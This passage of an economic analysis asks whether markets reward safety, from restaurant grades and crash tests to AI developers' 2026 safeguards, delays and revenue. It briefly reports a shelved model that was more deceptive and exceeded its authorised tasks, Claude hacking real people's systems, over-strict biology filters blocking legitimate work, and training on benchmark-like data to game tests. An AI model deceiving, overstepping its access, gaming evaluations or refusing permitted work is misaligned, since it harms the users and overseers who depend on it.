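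The second experiment raised the price of the labelled coffees. An 8% increase on the more expensive coffee left sales fairly steady, so revenue rose by about 8%. A 9% increase on the cheaper one cut its sales by 30%, as shoppers switched to cheap unlabelled coffee, and revenue fell by about 24%. The same label could therefore support a higher price with one group of customers but not another, which fits Arora and Gangopadhyay's model of cleaner products.

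Surveys can greatly overstate how much customers will pay for ethical products. Hainmueller and colleagues cited a 2006 poll in which more than 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents extra per pound for Fair Trade coffee, a premium of about 16%. Yet Fair Trade coffee made up only a little over 3% of the retail coffee market. People who answer a survey may want to seem generous, and they don't have to spend the money they say they would. Polls in which people or companies say they would pay more for safer AI may overstate demand for the same reasons.

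### Privacy ratings in online shopping

Privacy policies resemble AI safety documents in that companies publish them, few customers read them and fewer can judge them. In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007) tested whether a simple rating would make shoppers consider privacy. Their search engine listed real online shops and showed zero to four green boxes beside a shop, depending on how well its policy protected customers' data.

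The researchers recruited shoppers in Pittsburgh and excluded the 12.5% of applicants who saw little privacy risk in online shopping. Participants received $45 and used their own credit cards to buy a pack of batteries and a vibrator, which cost about $15 each. They could keep the change, so choosing a more expensive shop left them with less money. The cheapest shop was listed first and had no privacy rating. The next few shops offered steadily more privacy at higher prices.

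The study had 48 participants in three groups. One group saw no boxes. Another read that the boxes rated how accessible a shop's website was for people with impaired vision, a factor few shoppers had said they considered. The third read that the boxes rated privacy.

Shoppers who saw privacy ratings paid 59 cents more for the batteries and 62 cents more for the vibrator than shoppers who saw no boxes, about 4% more in each case. According to *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011), an announcement by INFORMS, whose journal published the final version of the study, 47.4% of shoppers who saw the ratings bought their batteries from the shop with the highest privacy rating, compared with 5.6% of those without ratings. Boxes about accessibility made no significant difference, so shoppers were responding to the privacy information rather than to the mere presence of boxes.

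The experiment does not show how much people would pay for privacy in general. The sums were tiny, the money came from the researchers, and the sample was small and included only people who already worried about privacy. Without ratings, 83% of battery purchases went to the cheapest shop, but that shop was also listed first, and some participants may have clicked on it to finish sooner. The boxes reflected each shop's own statement of its policy, so shoppers rewarded shops for promises that nobody had checked.

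### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

Carmakers have long tried to sell safety. For its 1956 models, Ford introduced stronger door latches and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly in a crash, and it offered seat belts and padded dashboards as options. It raised its advertising budget by 30%, to about $21.8 million, and set aside a third of that for safety. Within months Ford's sales were trailing those of its main rival, Chevrolet, and in March 1956 the company switched to advertising style and horsepower. Many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell," according to *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, a note on one of the advertisements by The Henry Ford museum.

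Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US road safety agency, disputed that conclusion. Factory sales fell 26.6% across the industry in 1956 and 25.5% at Ford, whose share of new registrations rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year while Ford had barely changed its own, so buyers had a reason unrelated to safety to prefer Chevrolet. Some Ford officials thought the campaign had sold about 200,000 extra cars.

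The options give a better measure of demand, because buyers had to pay extra for them. Ford said that 45% of its 1956 cars were ordered with padding and that one buyer in seven ordered belts, although another count put the share ordering belts at 11%. By comparison, only 4% of buyers had ordered power steering in its first year. McNamara, the executive behind the campaign, told Congress that Ford suddenly needed 1,000 belt buckles a day from manufacturers used to supplying about 50 a month. Still, most Ford buyers did not order belts, and across the industry probably no more than 7% of buyers did.

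Buyers also had little way of knowing whether a seat belt would hold. The industry had no settled standard, and dozens of new manufacturers had entered the market. In early 1956 the magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands and found that two-thirds failed to meet minimum requirements, including belts offered as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs. Careful manufacturers faced something close to Akerlof's used-car market, where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones.

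Sales may not have been the only reason Ford stopped. Ronan repeated an account by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who wrote that executives at General Motors, which owned Chevrolet, pressed Ford to end the campaign. They argued that talk of collisions made people uneasy about driving and would hurt every carmaker. If they were right, a firm that advertises its protection also reminds customers of the danger, and its rivals share the loss. Nobody has measured how large that effect was in 1956.

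### Crash-test ratings

Car buyers now have crash-test ratings, which they lacked in 1956. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that insurers set up, has published them since the 1990s. It rates each car as good, acceptable, marginal or poor in each test, and gives the best performers a "Top Safety Pick" award.

The institute has tried to measure how its ratings affect sales. In August 2012 it published the results of a new test that simulates a crash involving only the front corner of a car, and Volvo's S60 was one of only two midsize luxury cars to earn a good rating. IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013) describes a survey in which 206 Volvo dealerships reported that sales of the S60 rose 41% from the week before the announcement to the week after, and sales of all Volvos rose 18%. When the institute tested small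 SUVs the next year, Subaru dealers reported a 14% rise for the well-rated Forester, while Jeep dealers reported a 2% fall for the poorly rated Patriot.

These figures are weak evidence for a lasting effect. They compare a single week with the week before, they come from dealers' reports, and the organisation that collected them wants carmakers to believe that its ratings matter. The 41% also covers only the dealers that supplied sales figures, according to the abstract of *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test*. The publicity does not always work, either. Broadcasts of the institute's crash tests on NBC's *Dateline* programme affected neither carmakers' market shares nor their share prices.

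Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, estimated the value of a Top Safety Pick award separately from the quality of the car. They compared cars that had the same test results but faced different award requirements, which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety changes almost every year. A car rated "acceptable" in one test might qualify one year and miss the award the next, when the institute required "good".

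A study of new car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019 estimated that a safety award raised demand for a model by about 11%. A typical model with 0.6% of the market would rise to about 0.66%. The estimate includes the effect of advertising, because manufacturers and dealers promote the cars that win, so it is a good measure of the award's value to the company but a poor measure of how closely buyers study safety.

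### What made safety sell

Buyers in these markets relied on a simple mark rather than their own safety expertise. Someone other than the seller provided the mark at or near the moment of choice, and it let buyers compare otherwise similar products whose prices differed by a few per cent or not at all. Before 1998, Los Angeles diners ate at the same restaurants without rewarding the clean ones, even though the county already had the scores.

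A simple mark also limits how much safety a firm can profit from providing. Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, point out that a carmaker gets no credit for safety beyond the threshold for a badge, and so has no incentive to provide it. They used American car sales from 2013 to 2017 to simulate what would happen if buyers saw an exact safety score instead. In the simulation, buyers would choose different cars and road deaths would fall by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year, unless manufacturers responded by investing much less in safety. Some of the Los Angeles restaurants clustered at exactly 90 points may also have stopped improving once they reached the threshold.

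Sellers can also work to improve their grade instead of the quality it is meant to measure. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie warned that health insurers given report cards might adjust their behaviour to get the best grade, even where the criteria did not suit patients. An AI developer can do this more easily, by training a model on material that resembles a published test.

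The AI market has no equivalent of the hygiene grades that some restaurants post in their windows. The Future of Life Institute's letter grades come closest, but the institute grades companies' conduct rather than their products. A customer downloading an app also would not see the grades unless they looked for them.

A trusted mark could make safety measures much more profitable. The hypothetical developer in the earlier example lost $20 million a year on a classifier that raised sales by 1%. If a certificate for the classifier raised sales by 5%, roughly the gap between restaurants graded A and B in Los Angeles, the developer would gain $180 million a year. However, diners have a personal reason to avoid food poisoning, while a misuse classifier mainly protects other people. The coffee experiment suggests that some customers would favor a product with the classifier at an equal price, but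 many would leave if it cost more.

### ChatGPT and Claude after the Pentagon dispute

The clearest AI case so far began on Friday 27 February 2026, when Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Users of the two companies' apps reacted at once. The table shows estimates of daily changes in the United States from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, as reported by Lee (2026) in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*.

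| Change from the previous day | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |

American uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose by 295% from Friday to Saturday, and its one-star reviews rose by 775% that day. Over the four days to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous month. Claude reached first place in Apple's American App Store on the Saturday, and on 2 March it passed ChatGPT in daily American downloads for the first time.

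The switch was smaller than the percentages make it look. Claude's daily users grew by about 27% over the three days, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger, so at that ratio the gain equalled less than 0.5% of ChatGPT's users. Much of ChatGPT's fall in daily users was probably a normal weekend dip, since Lee put the total only 2% below the previous week's. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose 3% on the Monday. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, also grew faster than usual.

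Claude led the App Store only briefly. By mid-March ChatGPT was back in first place, with Claude second and Gemini third, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store after DoD deal controversy*. A chart position mostly reflects recent downloads rather than use, so Claude's drop to second place means that the rush of new users had slowed within about two weeks, but not that those users had left.

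Claude was already rising in the App Store before the dispute. It ranked 124th on 28 January, by Sensor Tower's count, and entered the top ten in early February after Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that it had stayed in the top ten ever since, but Lee put it more than 20 places below first on 22 February. If Quiroz-Gutierrez is right, the advertisements produced most of Claude's rise and the dispute added only the last few places, but if Lee is right, the dispute contributed more. Anthropic had also just given Claude a feature for importing a user's saved information from other chatbots, which made switching easier.

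The episode is especially useful as evidence because a change in model quality cannot explain the sudden jump. Claude was no more capable or better tested on Saturday than on Thursday, but the public had learned more about Anthropic's conduct. Customers do sometimes reward a company for refusing business on principle, at least for a few weeks.

The episode is much weaker evidence that customers reward safety as an engineer would measure it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI's contract also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If that was accurate, the two companies had similar limits on paper, and users were responding to who had stood up to the government. Politics also played a part. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that people leaving ChatGPT pointed to a $25 million donation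 by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group that supports President Trump. A company that took an equally firm stand in testing for dangerous capabilities, with no famous opponent, would probably have drawn far less attention.

The financial reward is also hard to judge. Revenue from subscriptions bought in the Claude app rose by 28% on the Friday and 25% on the Saturday, or 60% over the two days. The Pentagon deal that OpenAI took over was worth up to $200 million. Matching that would take about 830,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a year, before counting the cost of serving them. The military may never pay a contract's full value, so the number needed could be smaller.

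Over a longer period, American users have moved between chatbots for other reasons. ChatGPT's share of daily users in the United States fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, before the dispute, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.1%, according to figures from the analytics firm Apptopia quoted by 9to5Mac. Google's AI laboratory scored lower than OpenAI in the Future of Life Institute's index, so the biggest shift in these figures does not look like a move towards the safer company. Google could offer Gemini to the huge number of people who already used its other products.

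### Business buyers

Companies that buy AI, unlike people who download an app, can test it on their own work and have their lawyers read the contract before signing. Tsoy's model implies that these companies will pay for reliability but not for protection against misuse by strangers.

There is much less evidence about why companies choose one supplier over another. 9to5Mac noted that Anthropic had focused on businesses and developers for years before the Pentagon dispute, while also publishing safety research that made it a reference point for responsible AI. Both could have brought in customers. Axios attributed Claude's success with large companies to a series of product launches that businesses could adopt quickly. This suggests that the product attracted those companies rather than the safety policy, but it is a reporter's judgement, not a measurement.

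Developers also seem not to choose models mainly by safety reputation. OpenRouter, a service through which developers can reach many companies' models, publishes data on how much its customers use each one. In February 2026 its most-used model came from MiniMax, a Chinese company that the Future of Life Institute did not grade. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was fifth, and OpenAI's highest-ranked model was thirteenth. If safety reputation had been the main criterion, Anthropic and OpenAI should have been near the top. But OpenRouter's customers have made an effort to compare models, which may make them more sensitive to price and performance than a bank or a hospital would be.

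Market share figures alone cannot show whether customers reward safer products. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which frequently publishes estimates of how companies divide their AI spending, is an investor in Anthropic and gains when Anthropic looks successful. The payments company Ramp bases its AI Index on what its business customers pay, rather than on buyers' memories or an investor's survey. But payment records do not show whether a buyer wanted safety or coding ability.

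If companies buy coding ability, orders should jump when a supplier releases a better model and gradually fall when a rival overtakes it, whatever happens to either firm's safety policy. If they buy safety, a safer supplier should keep customers even when its model is not the best, and should be able to charge more than an equally capable rival. An experiment like the one with coffee could test whether buyers will pay more for safety by offering purchasing managers the same model at several prices, with and without an independent safety certificate.

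Safety could also matter to business customers only as a minimum requirement. A purchasing department may reject any supplier that fails its security questionnaire, then choose among the rest by price and performance. If business customers buy this way, a developer that falls short of the standard would lose many of them, while one that goes far past it would gain no sales by doing so.

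## What extra safeguards cost in sales and time

A safeguard can make a product fail a buyer's minimum requirement. Many banks, hospitals and law firms will send confidential material to an AI supplier only under a contract that guarantees zero data retention, meaning the supplier stores none of their prompts or outputs. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew that guarantee for its most capable models to detect misuse. Some customers refused to use the models, OpenAI offered them an alternative, and Anthropic changed its policy within three months.

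### The 30-day storage rule

Under a rule that took effect on 9 June, Anthropic would keep every prompt and output from what it calls Mythos-class models for 30 days. It would then delete them unless its automated systems had flagged the content or the law required the company to keep it. These models included Claude Fable 5, which anyone could buy, and Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology.

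Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explained that the retention rule changed nothing for consumers, because the company already stored their conversations. The rule affected only organisations that had agreements for zero data retention. Forrester, a technology research firm, warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that the rule overrode those agreements and applied even when the organisations used Claude through another company's platform.

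Anthropic wanted the data because some misuse is visible only across many requests. A filter that checks one request and then discards it cannot connect the stages of an espionage or extortion campaign, each of which may look harmless. Thieves who use a business customer's stolen credentials are also hard to spot without a record of how that customer normally behaves. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, also told reporters that risks often emerge over several interactions, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. No law required either company to store customers' data for this purpose, so Anthropic was exceeding the legal minimum.

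Anthropic's data retention requirement was a safeguard that went beyond what the law required. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) named Microsoft among the companies that restricted internal use. Willing also reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data with Anthropic would break privacy rules.

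The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would then have held the foundation's private questions. Anthropic lost an independent score that might have helped it sell the model.

The rule also made work for customers who accepted the reason for it. Anthropic acknowledged in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that a business that lets a new supplier store its data has to tell its own customers, amend contracts and check how the supplier protects the data. Some companies may have decided not to buy because of the paperwork.

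In an August risk report, which Axios quoted, Anthropic wrote that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". The cost depends heavily on whether competitors adopt the same rule. If every leading developer had stored data, customers who wanted the strongest models could not have avoided the rule by switching, and the safeguard would have driven away only a small share of sales. Likewise, the imaginary developer's misuse classifier lost money as a voluntary measure but made money once a law imposed it on everyone.

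OpenAI did not follow, and said on 19 August, about a week after the report, that businesses could use its most advanced models without giving up zero retention. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that would look for patterns of misuse in data that stayed on the customer's own infrastructure or that OpenAI stored under encryption keys its staff did not hold. OpenAI would receive only a label for the kind of activity detected.

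The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule, and the company confirmed this at the start of September. Under its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of that data and sends any warnings to the customer's staff, without review by Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it had developed the system with more than 100 customers and talked to a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue. That much consultation must have started before 19 August, so OpenAI's announcement may have hastened the change but probably did not cause it alone.

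In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day storage as the default for every model in the class, including the new Fable 5.2. Eligible organisations may use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications, under a temporary arrangement that Anthropic can withdraw. Anthropic's real-time filters still check these customers' requests, but the company lacks the stored records it would need to find an attack spread over several weeks. In August it had called such records essential. Anthropic kept these customers by accepting, for some months, the gap it had introduced the rule to close.

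If the new system works, Anthropic will have spent engineering time to avoid losing customers. The company does not charge for the system, and customers pay their cloud provider for the storage. But DeepLearning.AI pointed out that neither developer had explained how its software can examine data that its staff cannot see, or had published an independent audit. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the designs that customers prefer catch as much misuse as the design they rejected.

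### What happened to revenue

The third quarter of 2026 began three weeks after the storage rule and ended a month after Anthropic relaxed it, so the rule's effect should appear in that quarter's results. The table combines figures from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026). OpenAI's first-quarter figure is calculated from its second-quarter growth.

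| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $4.8bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Change from previous quarter | – | +144% | +47% |
| OpenAI's revenue | about $5.7bn | $6.7bn | $10bn |
| Change from previous quarter | – | +18% | almost +50% |

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply while OpenAI's accelerated, which is consistent with business customers moving to the supplier that did not store their data. However, the two companies grew at nearly the same rate in the third quarter, and Anthropic added more revenue ($5.4 billion) than OpenAI ($3.3 billion). Growth of 144% in three months is also very hard to repeat, even without a new safeguard.

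The companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. In October OpenAI gave its annualised revenue as about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Axios reported that month that the higher figure had counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does ("OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported"). If the same ratio held throughout the quarter, OpenAI's $10 billion would be about $14 billion by Anthropic's method.

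A quarterly total can also hide a slowdown within the quarter. Blodget estimated that Anthropic's sales barely grew between July and September, even though the quarterly total rose 47%. Sales had climbed so steeply during the spring that holding their June level would have produced a much higher total. The monthly estimates are approximate because Blodget based them on news reports, but they place the slowdown in the months when the storage rule was in force.

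In the same months, a government export-control order took Fable 5 off the market within days of its launch, so some buyers may have turned elsewhere before they had to decide about data storage. Anthropic also said that price reductions and contractual discounts had cut its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Without them, its growth would have been a little over 50% instead of 47%. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that new models, "aggressive price cuts" and a greater focus on AI agents had restored OpenAI's momentum.

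The quality of rival models may have mattered more than either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) attributed the weak quarter to customers' dislike of three recent Opus models, OpenAI's impressive new Astra model, a possible summer dip in demand, and the storage rule. Anthropic discussed the rule in the prospectus, which shows that it thought the problem worth telling investors about. But a company has to describe many risks in a prospectus, and the discussion doesn't show how much money Anthropic lost.

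Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, also mentioned competition from Google, whose Gemini 4 Carbon outperformed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks. But Google introduced that model in late October, so it cannot explain results for the quarter that ended in September.

Two further facts suggest that the rule cost Anthropic less than the list of unhappy customers implies. A bank that refused Fable 5 could keep using Anthropic's older models with zero retention. Unless the bank moved to a competitor, Anthropic lost only the difference between what the bank would have spent on Fable and what it spent on the older models. Anthropic also needed more computing capacity than it had reserved and paid a premium to get it at short notice, which cost about $5 billion in the quarter, according to Deutscher. A supplier short of capacity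 loses less when customers leave, because it can sell the capacity to others or avoid buying more at a high price.

If the rule reduced Anthropic's third-quarter sales by 3%, or about $500 million, growth would have been about 51% without it, a difference that nobody could detect in the published totals. Anthropic could measure the effect by comparing customers who had zero-retention agreements with similar customers who did not, before and after 9 June. It could check the result in September, when some of the first group regained zero retention. The company has not published such a comparison.

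### Filters that stop legitimate work

The storage rule was unusual because customers objected to it before using the product. Misuse classifiers annoy customers once they are using it, by mistaking ordinary work for something dangerous. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company's biological safeguards were so strict that biologists joked about them, and that rivals sometimes used this to win customers.

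Amodei said Anthropic kept the filters so strict because trials of how much its models could help people do dangerous biological work had produced worrying results, and because it had blocked possible attempts to use the models for bioweapons.

A low rate of false alarms can still hurt sales if they are concentrated in a small group of customers. Suppose that biologists provide 1% of the imaginary developer's $10 billion revenue, and that a filter wrongly interrupts a tenth of their requests and nobody else's. If all customers use the service equally, false alarms affect only one request in a thousand across the company. But a biologist who uses the model all day is interrupted several times, and a competitor can aim its sales pitch at biologists. If a third of them left, the developer would lose about $33 million in sales and $17 million in profit a year.

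A developer can reduce the harm from false alarms by offering something other than a refusal. When Fable 5 flags a request as possibly dangerous, it switches the user to an earlier, less capable model, according to Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt. A biologist flagged by mistake still gets an answer, but a weaker one than the customer paid for.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it said that it was addressing customer feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards", Willing reported. This supports Amodei's claim that the safeguards irritated customers. Only Amodei claims that competitors exploited the irritation, and he had an interest in showing that Anthropic loses sales because of its caution. Neither statement includes a figure for the lost sales.

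### The delay of Mythos

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In between, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote, as quoted by Constantin.

The profit that a firm loses through such a delay, T in the earlier sum, is roughly

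T = D × S × m

where D is the number of months of lead that it gives up, S is the extra monthly sales that the new model would have brought in, and m is the margin on those sales. For Mythos, D was at most about four months. Anthropic's total revenue from February to May was about $11 billion, assuming that sales were spread evenly within each quarter. The table shows the lost profit for different guesses about the other two inputs.

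| Extra sales over the four months | Lost profit at a 20% margin | Lost profit at a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5% ($0.55bn) | $0.11bn | $0.28bn |
| 20% ($2.2bn) | $0.44bn | $1.1bn |
| 50% ($5.5bn) | $1.1bn | $2.75bn |

The highest result is 25 times the lowest, and no published figure shows which row or column is right. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled while it held the model back. Customers were evidently willing to buy its existing products, but they might have bought much more if a better model had been available.

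The margin on one additional sale, m, depends mainly on the price of the computing power needed to serve it. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% in the third quarter and OpenAI's was −109%, but these figures don't measure m because they include the cost of research and of training future models, which the companies would pay anyway. Anthropic's m may have been small in the spring if it was already buying expensive short-term capacity then, as it was in the summer.

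The lead lost to a delay is also uncertain. A four-month delay shortens a company's lead by four months only if rivals keep advancing at the same pace and the company gets nothing from the model in the meantime. A developer can use a model for its own research while withholding it from customers, so its next model need not be late. Rivals also cannot study or copy the outputs of a model they cannot use.

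Some sales are only postponed. A customer who wanted Mythos in March may have bought Fable in June and spent the same money later. But AI models have short commercial lives. Fable 5.1 arrived on 31 August, twelve weeks after Fable 5, so the delay lasted longer than Fable 5's time as the newest model in its line. Sales missed in a model's best months are hard to recover when its successor follows so soon.

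In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had first had such a model about eight months earlier, so half of its lead over Z.ai in that skill had passed before the public could buy anything comparable. OpenAI and Google may have caught up sooner, in which case Anthropic lost a larger share of its lead over them.

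### Paused training and a shelved model at OpenAI

OpenAI also said on 18 August, the day before it announced its zero-retention system, that it had paused some of the work of training new models to deal with safety concerns. Anthropic said it saw no current need to do the same, Axios reported. That week, Anthropic had the stricter policy on customer data but OpenAI had the stricter policy on training, so ranking companies by overall caution can mislead.

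In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (Reuters, September 2026).

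OpenAI shelved the model because of its own tests, not because of a government order like the one that took Fable 5 off the market in June. But California penalises large developers that break their own published safety frameworks, so if the standards Jain mentioned were part of OpenAI's framework, ignoring them and releasing the model could have been illegal. In that case, the decision may have been partly legal compliance, though OpenAI had chosen to make the commitment.

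The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra also differ from the dangers that a biology filter guards against. If an agent deceives a business that has given it access to files, or exceeds its instructions, that business is harmed first. Withholding such a model protects the developer's customers as well as strangers, and may keep those customers from leaving. If OpenAI had released the model, refunds, repairs and cancelled contracts might have used up some of what it gave up in October.

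OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50% in the quarter when it announced both decisions, but that growth is weak evidence of what they cost. The paused training would have produced models for later sale, and news of the shelved model came only two days before the quarter ended. The growth came from models OpenAI had already released.

October and November 2026 are better months for judging the effect on sales. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, according to Dina, and still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune (December 2026), in "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...". OpenAI said its revenue was "rapidly growing". In November it had acknowledged, in "Managing frontier AI risk", that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

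Caution could explain why OpenAI's revenue was flat in the months when a planned model was missing, but so could competition and price cuts. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in late October and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and either could have drawn customers away. OpenAI had also cut its prices, so it had to sell more to earn the same amount. Any gap in its range was short, because it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

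By the same formula, a model that raised sales by 5% would bring in about $200 million a month for a company with $50 billion in annual sales. A two-month delay would cost about $400 million in sales and less in profit. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so a short delay would barely change its finances unless customers who left during the delay stayed away.

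### Amodei's list and its critics

Amodei's remarks about Mythos and the biology filters come from a long post on X replying to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. On 19 October Calvin wrote that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of a dispute over its leaked draft of a federal AI bill. He listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that fitted poorly with its reputation for caution. Two days later Amodei listed nine other things the company had done, which he described as commercially costly and good for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises both lists and reproduces the reply.

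Amodei's nine were:

- support for California's SB 53 and other state laws
- strict biological safeguards
- the delay of Mythos
- an essay on policy, *Policy on the AI Exponential*
- the dispute with the Pentagon
- support for export controls
- a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control
- long public reports on its models and their risks
- a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund

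Only some of these are safeguards. The strict filters, the delay and the refused sales change what Anthropic sells or to whom, and so did the limits that led to the dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's support for the laws and export controls is political, as is the essay, and the stock contribution is a gift. A political position may hurt the company if it angers the government, but it may also help the company. A safety law costs a firm least if the firm already meets it, as Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts, and export controls hold back Chinese competitors. Amodei said that supporting SB 53 had been "politically perilous" for Anthropic, and that it had argued for a stronger law than the one California passed.

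The 30-day storage rule does not appear in Mowshowitz's summary of the list, although Anthropic said publicly in August that it expected the rule to hurt its business. By October the company had softened the rule.

Calvin's list covered how fast Anthropic was building AI and the promises it had weakened. The first four items were an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion in computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the fact that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Two more were about safety frameworks. The third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's main framework, dropped a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not show that the risks were acceptable. Anthropic was also the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which had no binding rules on its internal use of models.

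The last three items concerned how Anthropic dealt with government:

- It sent Congress a letter, which it later withdrew in part, blaming a misconfiguration when Claude had hacked real people's systems.
- It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after an agreement between the White House and AI companies.
- It circulated a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

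Amodei called the four items about expansion ordinary business and defended the changes to the frameworks as necessary for flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three better, and he took responsibility for them.

A developer can avoid California's penalties for breaking its ambitious commitments by writing a separate compliance framework for the law to enforce and leaving those commitments out of it. This costs less than making the commitments binding, but it gives customers and regulators less reason to believe them.

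Both lists can be accurate, because a company can give up sales for safety and still race to build more powerful models. Amodei's argument requires Anthropic to do both. He wrote that Anthropic's example influences other companies far more when its models are among the best. By that reasoning, a safeguard that made Anthropic fall behind would defeat its own purpose. The same reasoning can justify almost any step that keeps the company in front, including the spending that Calvin listed.

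Anthropic's conduct fits this limit. It delayed one model for four months when it believed it was ahead, relaxed the storage rule after a rival declined to adopt the same one, and dropped its promise to pause even if other firms did not. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company even if no other firm did, but would adopt the rest of its proposal for pacing AI development only if the whole industry did.

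### Was the caution marketing?

The cautious choices may never have cost Anthropic much, because they advertised its products. The case is strongest for Mythos, since Anthropic also claimed a technical lead that the public could not test when it announced the restriction. Masnick wrote in June that the announcement was either "the greatest marketing hype ever" or an appropriate level of caution, and probably something in between. People in the industry had told him that the tool was good and useful but not magical. If they were right, Anthropic gave up fewer sales by withholding it than its announcement implied.

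Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% in the quarter when it was rationing Mythos. The publicity about the model may have contributed, but so may demand for Anthropic's existing coding tools, and the company was already growing very quickly. Partners with early access could report on the model's abilities, which made the claim about them more credible than an advertisement, but there were too few partners to show how many customers the publicity attracted.

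The marketing theory doesn't explain the other safeguards well. Telling banks that a product will store their confidential data doesn't help sell it, and Anthropic predicted that this rule would be unpopular. Rivals can point to strict biology filters when selling their own products. A company that wanted only the reputation could have announced a powerful filter and quietly set it to interrupt fewer people, since customers can't easily judge how well a filter stops attacks.

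A safeguard can improve a company's reputation and still cost it money. The delay of Mythos may have attracted some sales (a in the earlier sum) and lost others (T). Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, accepted that Amodei's nine choices came at substantial cost and did not think that any was a "nefarious scheme", but thought that other legitimate considerations, including some that the public could not see, had left Anthropic no real choice in several cases. A shortage of computing power might have been one of them for Mythos, since a company that cannot serve a new model to everyone loses little by restricting it.

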